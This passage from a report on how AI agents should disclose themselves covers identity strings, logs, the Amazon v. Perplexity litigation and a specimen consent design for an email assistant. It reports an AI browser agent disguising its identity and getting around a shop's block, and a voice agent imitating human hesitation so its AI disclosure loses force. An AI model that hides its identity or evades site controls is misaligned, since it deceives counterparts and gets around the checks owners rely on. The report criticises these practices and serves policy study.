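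Ordinary code can detect a deletion or count an email's recipients, but it can't recognise that a polite paragraph gives up the user's claim against a landlord. An email assistant therefore needs checks by a model as well as by code, and users should know which of their protections depend on the model's judgement.

### An identity that software can read, and a log

A receiving program reads an agent's identity equally reliably every time, so repeated disclosure doesn't cause fatigue. The program could then warn a receptionist, ask the user to confirm an order or send the agent to a page built for software. A log of the agent's actions lets the user, or anyone the agent has harmed, find out later what happened.

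Jenkins and colleagues warn that an AI agent's log can become a form of surveillance. For example, an auditor of a medical agent needs a record of its decisions, and that record contains the patient's private information. They suggest layered logs, where different people can open different parts, and deleting routine data sooner than evidence of an incident. A log passes their test if users, regulators and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

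If software can read an agent's identity, a company can also block that agent automatically. This has led to the most important dispute so far over whether agents must identify themselves.

### Amazon and Perplexity

When a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the browser and could also name an AI agent. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop on the user's behalf. The AI Agent Index found no evidence that Comet identifies itself to people or websites, and it notes reports that Comet's user-agent string is the same as Google Chrome's.

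In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025), writing for Amazon, told Perplexity that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. Kaba argued that identification lets a shop watch for security risks, restrict agents that serve customers badly and talk to their makers. According to Kaba, Amazon blocked Perplexity's Comet browser in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the browser's identifying string.

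In a blog post reposted by Sneos (2025), Perplexity answered that "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you", because the assistant acts with the user's own login, permissions and rights, and companies have no right to discriminate between users by their choice of AI. Educated Guesswork explains that an agent inside a browser uses the same links and buttons as the user, so it works on a site whether or not the site's owner wants it to.

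Perplexity has a point about discrimination, because a shop that learns which customers use a rival's agent can refuse them for reasons unrelated to security. Amazon had shown its own shopping agent months earlier, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, and part of Kaba's complaint is that Comet's users miss Amazon's recommendations and its offer to add items to an existing delivery.

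Disguising agents is a poor remedy for unfair refusals. It would be better to limit the reasons for which a large shop may turn an agent away, while still requiring the agent to identify itself. Perplexity's Comet assistant also differs from a friend who runs an errand, because it sends screenshots of the pages to the company's servers, which send back its next steps. And making an agent "indistinguishable from you" becomes plain deception when it deals with a person, such as a seller who answers questions in a chat window.

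In March 2026 a federal judge in California, who had called the case close, ordered Perplexity under anti-hacking laws to keep its assistant out of Amazon's shop. The appeals court suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the missing identification was "at the core of the dispute", but the court based its decision on who enters Amazon's computers. It held that the user does, with the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably had not entered them.

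The court worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping with unauthorised access. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the judges to reject that reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The judges stressed that they were not creating general law for AI agents, and that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

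Amazon then turned to its terms, and on 20 September it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. A day later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves. The accusation could matter because the August ruling left open whether different facts about Perplexity's control over its assistant would change the result. The amended complaint does not appear to have led to a ruling yet.

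The blocked users saw a popup stating that the agent's access broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If that argument succeeds, an agent that hides its identity may put its user in breach of contract, and the user would want to know that before switching it on.

The Muse case also shows why shops want agents to have names. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list the automated visitors they want to keep out. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Amazon could not list Muse there because Muse had no name to list. Amazon blocked it anyway, so staying anonymous did not protect Muse's users. Agents that identify themselves may not fare better, since Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If large shops refuse every agent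 that gives its name, few agents will give one voluntarily.

### How the norms compare

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Norm | People learn in time what matters | Doesn't depend on inattention | Survives repetition | Honest users don't lose out | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always announce AI | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Announce unless obvious | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | With a survey |
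| Answer truthfully when asked | Only if they ask | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| State purpose and on whose behalf | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Ask once, then only for costly actions | Users only | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Machine-readable identity and log | Only through software | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The norms that give counterparts the most information also place the heaviest burden on honest users. Combining norms is more promising than relying on any single one. Once an agent has announced that it is an AI, answering truthfully when asked adds little burden. A machine-readable identity can handle the repetitive part of disclosure, so the visible notice can focus on facts that change from one message to the next.

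### Does human-like speech undo the disclosure?

Drivers responded less to the Chinese freight platform's AI caller when it disclosed that it was an AI. The platform won those responses back by having the caller use fillers such as "uh" instead of a plain voice. Someone could defend the fillers by arguing that a natural voice is easier to listen to, and that a driver who has heard "I am an AI" knows the caller is an AI whatever it sounds like.

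But the driver hears one sentence that identifies the caller as an AI, then minutes of speech that sounds human. Disclosure should be judged by what the driver believes when accepting the load. A company could ask drivers at the end of a call who they had been talking to. If 95 in 100 answered correctly after a plain voice and 80 in 100 after a human-like one, the human-like voice would have misled 15 more in every 100.

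Some features of natural speech, such as clear phrasing and a sensible pace, make an offer easier to follow, but imitated hesitation doesn't. If the system needs a pause while it works, it can truthfully say "One moment, I'm checking."

A reasonable rule would allow a pleasant voice, forbid imitated hesitation and require the agent to repeat that it is an AI just before the other person commits to anything. The reminder would also show whether drivers accept loads because they like the voice or because some have forgotten or stopped believing the first announcement. Acceptances would drop after the reminder only in the second case.

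### Can a mandatory rule protect honest disclosers?

If every firm must disclose its use of AI, firms that disclose don't lose customers to competitors that stay silent. Suppose ten firms sell the same insurance with the same AI caller. If only one discloses, its customers can switch to the other nine, but if all ten do, they lose only the people who would rather not buy from an AI at all.

That second loss may be large, and no mandate will recover it. The customers in the 2019 experiment weren't comparing rival callers, but most of the sales disappeared when the chatbot identified itself. The rule is meant to allow part of such a drop, because those customers decided differently once they knew.

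A mandate also makes cheating more tempting as more people obey it. Imagine that AI writes half of all business emails and that the law requires those emails to be labelled. An unlabelled email has a 50% chance of being AI-written if no AI emails are labelled, 33% if half are, and 9% if 90% are. Readers who reason this way will trust unlabelled emails more as compliance rises, so each remaining cheat gains more from leaving off the label. Regulators therefore can't relax enforcement when compliance is high, and they will have to rely mostly on test calls or test emails, because AI detectors make mistakes.

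Schilke and Reimann found that people lose trust in someone who discloses AI use, whether the disclosure is required or voluntary. But if this loss shrinks as AI use comes to seem normal, a rule that makes AI use visible everywhere should shrink it faster.

People may distrust an AI's email partly because they suspect that nobody will take responsibility for it. A disclosure notice could address this by naming a person who will honour what the agent agrees to and giving their contact details. A competitor that hides its use of AI couldn't easily make the same promise without revealing the AI.

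### A specimen for the email assistant

The following arrangement is for an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. The user, Ruth Adler, is invented, and so are the figures and retention periods. When Ruth first opens the feature, this request fills the screen:

An honest consent request for an AI email assistant could read: "Should an AI assistant answer email for you? It will read all the mail in this account, including what people have told you in confidence, and answer routine messages without showing you the reply first. The mail it reads goes to our servers and to the company that runs the AI model. Both delete it within 30 days, and neither uses it to train AI. In our tests, users would have stopped about 3 in every 1,000 messages it sent. You can't take back a message once it has arrived. When it writes without your review, it will tell the recipient that it is an AI and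 what you asked it to do. Some people may answer less warmly. Some websites forbid AI agents, and it will not disguise itself to get in. It will ask you before it spends your money, shares private facts, or forwards or deletes anything. You can turn it off at the top of your inbox at any time." The buttons would read "Yes, turn it on" and "No, leave it off", and the assistant would stay off if the user closed the window.

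The two buttons have the same size and colour. Ruth says yes and asks the assistant to get the kitchen tap repaired this week and to keep it cheap. When it writes to a plumbing firm, the email begins:

> I am an AI assistant writing for Ruth Adler, who has not read this message. Ruth wants a kitchen tap repaired this week at a low price and will keep any appointment I make with you. If you would rather deal with Ruth, write "for Ruth" in your reply and I will leave it for Ruth to answer.

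The email also carries a hidden line in a fixed format that names the assistant and its maker and marks the message as not reviewed by a person, so that the firm's mail program can flag or sort it. If anyone asks whether they are dealing with an AI, the assistant says yes. If Ruth opens a draft in full and presses "Send as mine", the email goes out without the notice, because she has adopted it as her own.

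The assistant stops at the moments in this table.

| Before the assistant … | What detects the moment |
|---|---|
| forwards a message or an attachment | Ordinary code |
| deletes anything | Ordinary code |
| writes to more than five people at once | Ordinary code |
| accepts a contract or a cost above €50 | An AI check, which can miss cases |
| reveals something about anyone's health, money or private life | An AI check, which can miss cases |
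| answers bad news, an apology or a quarrel | An AI check, which can miss cases |

Each question shows the full text, every recipient and one sentence on the consequence, such as "This accepts an evening visit that costs €90 extra, and you can't take it back once the firm has read it." Ruth can choose between "Send it", "Don't send it" and "Don't send it, and accept no extra charges for this repair". Salerno and colleagues recommend this distinction. Repeated approvals become a standing rule only if Ruth confirms the rule in words.

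All other replies wait ten minutes in the outbox, where Ruth can cancel them. The log records the instruction, the message, the time and any approval. Ruth can read all of it, and a recipient can ask for the entries about messages they received. The company's staff see only times and types of action unless someone complains.

### The specimen against the tests

Ruth learns the main facts before deciding, and the firm learns them in the first lines of the email. The request would also hold up under careful reading. It clearly discloses the storage and the second company, which were among the facts that New York patients cared about most in the note-taking study. It also gives an error rate, because a vague warning might lead people to assume the worst. If a company would lose most of its users by showing this screen, those users probably object to how the product works.

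The arrangement is less honest towards people who write to Ruth. A friend who sends a confession can't know that an AI will read it until the assistant replies, at the earliest. A neighbour mentioned in an email may never find out. Ruth could warn close friends, and the assistant could skip mail from people on a private list, but neither step would help a stranger who writes for the first time.

The ten-minute wait helps only if Ruth looks at the waiting messages. Suppose the AI check misses 17% of the messages it should stop, the rate at which an early version of Claude Code's auto mode missed real overreach. Of 100 such messages, 17 would land in the outbox with the routine ones. If Ruth looks at one waiting message in five, she would catch about three of the 17, and the other 14 would go out.

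Repetition should be less of a problem here than with ordinary prompts. If the assistant sends 20 messages a day and two of them meet the conditions, Ruth answers 14 questions a week instead of the 140 she would answer if she had to approve every message. A plumbing firm that gets such emails all day will stop reading the words "I am an AI assistant", but it may keep reading the purpose and the promise, because those differ each time and affect the job.

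Ruth would still lose something by being open. If her assistant says it is an AI, it may get worse terms when it argues over the rent, like the players labelled AI in the bargaining game. Ruth can avoid this by writing to the landlord personally, but that takes more time. Only enforcement would stop a neighbour from both saving time and getting the better deal by using an assistant that imitates a human.

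An inspector can open test accounts, send them test messages and check that the notice, the hidden line and the truthful answer appear. Checking whether anyone reviewed a message is much harder. A company could put "Send as mine" where tired users press it by reflex, and the log would record a review that never took place. Inspectors also have to test whether a setting works. Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that users of Perplexity's Comet brought a class action in November 2026 over whether the switch that controls its access to browsing history works.

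Several parts of the specimen rest on evidence from other settings. The visible buttons and the rule that closing means no come from research on cookie banners, and the list of stops extends the findings on coding agents and Yan's simulated day. No experiment in this report tested the following parts in any setting:

- the statement that the user has not read the message
- the promise that a named person will keep the agreement
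- the option of replying to that person
- a purpose notice from an agent with nothing to hide, since the British notice also revealed orders to conceal the aim
- the published error rate, which might reassure people or frighten them
- the ten-minute wait, which Yan proposed but did not try
- the choice between refusing one action and refusing an approach

The promise is the part most worth testing first, because if it restores some of the trust lost through the announcement, companies would have their own reason to disclose.
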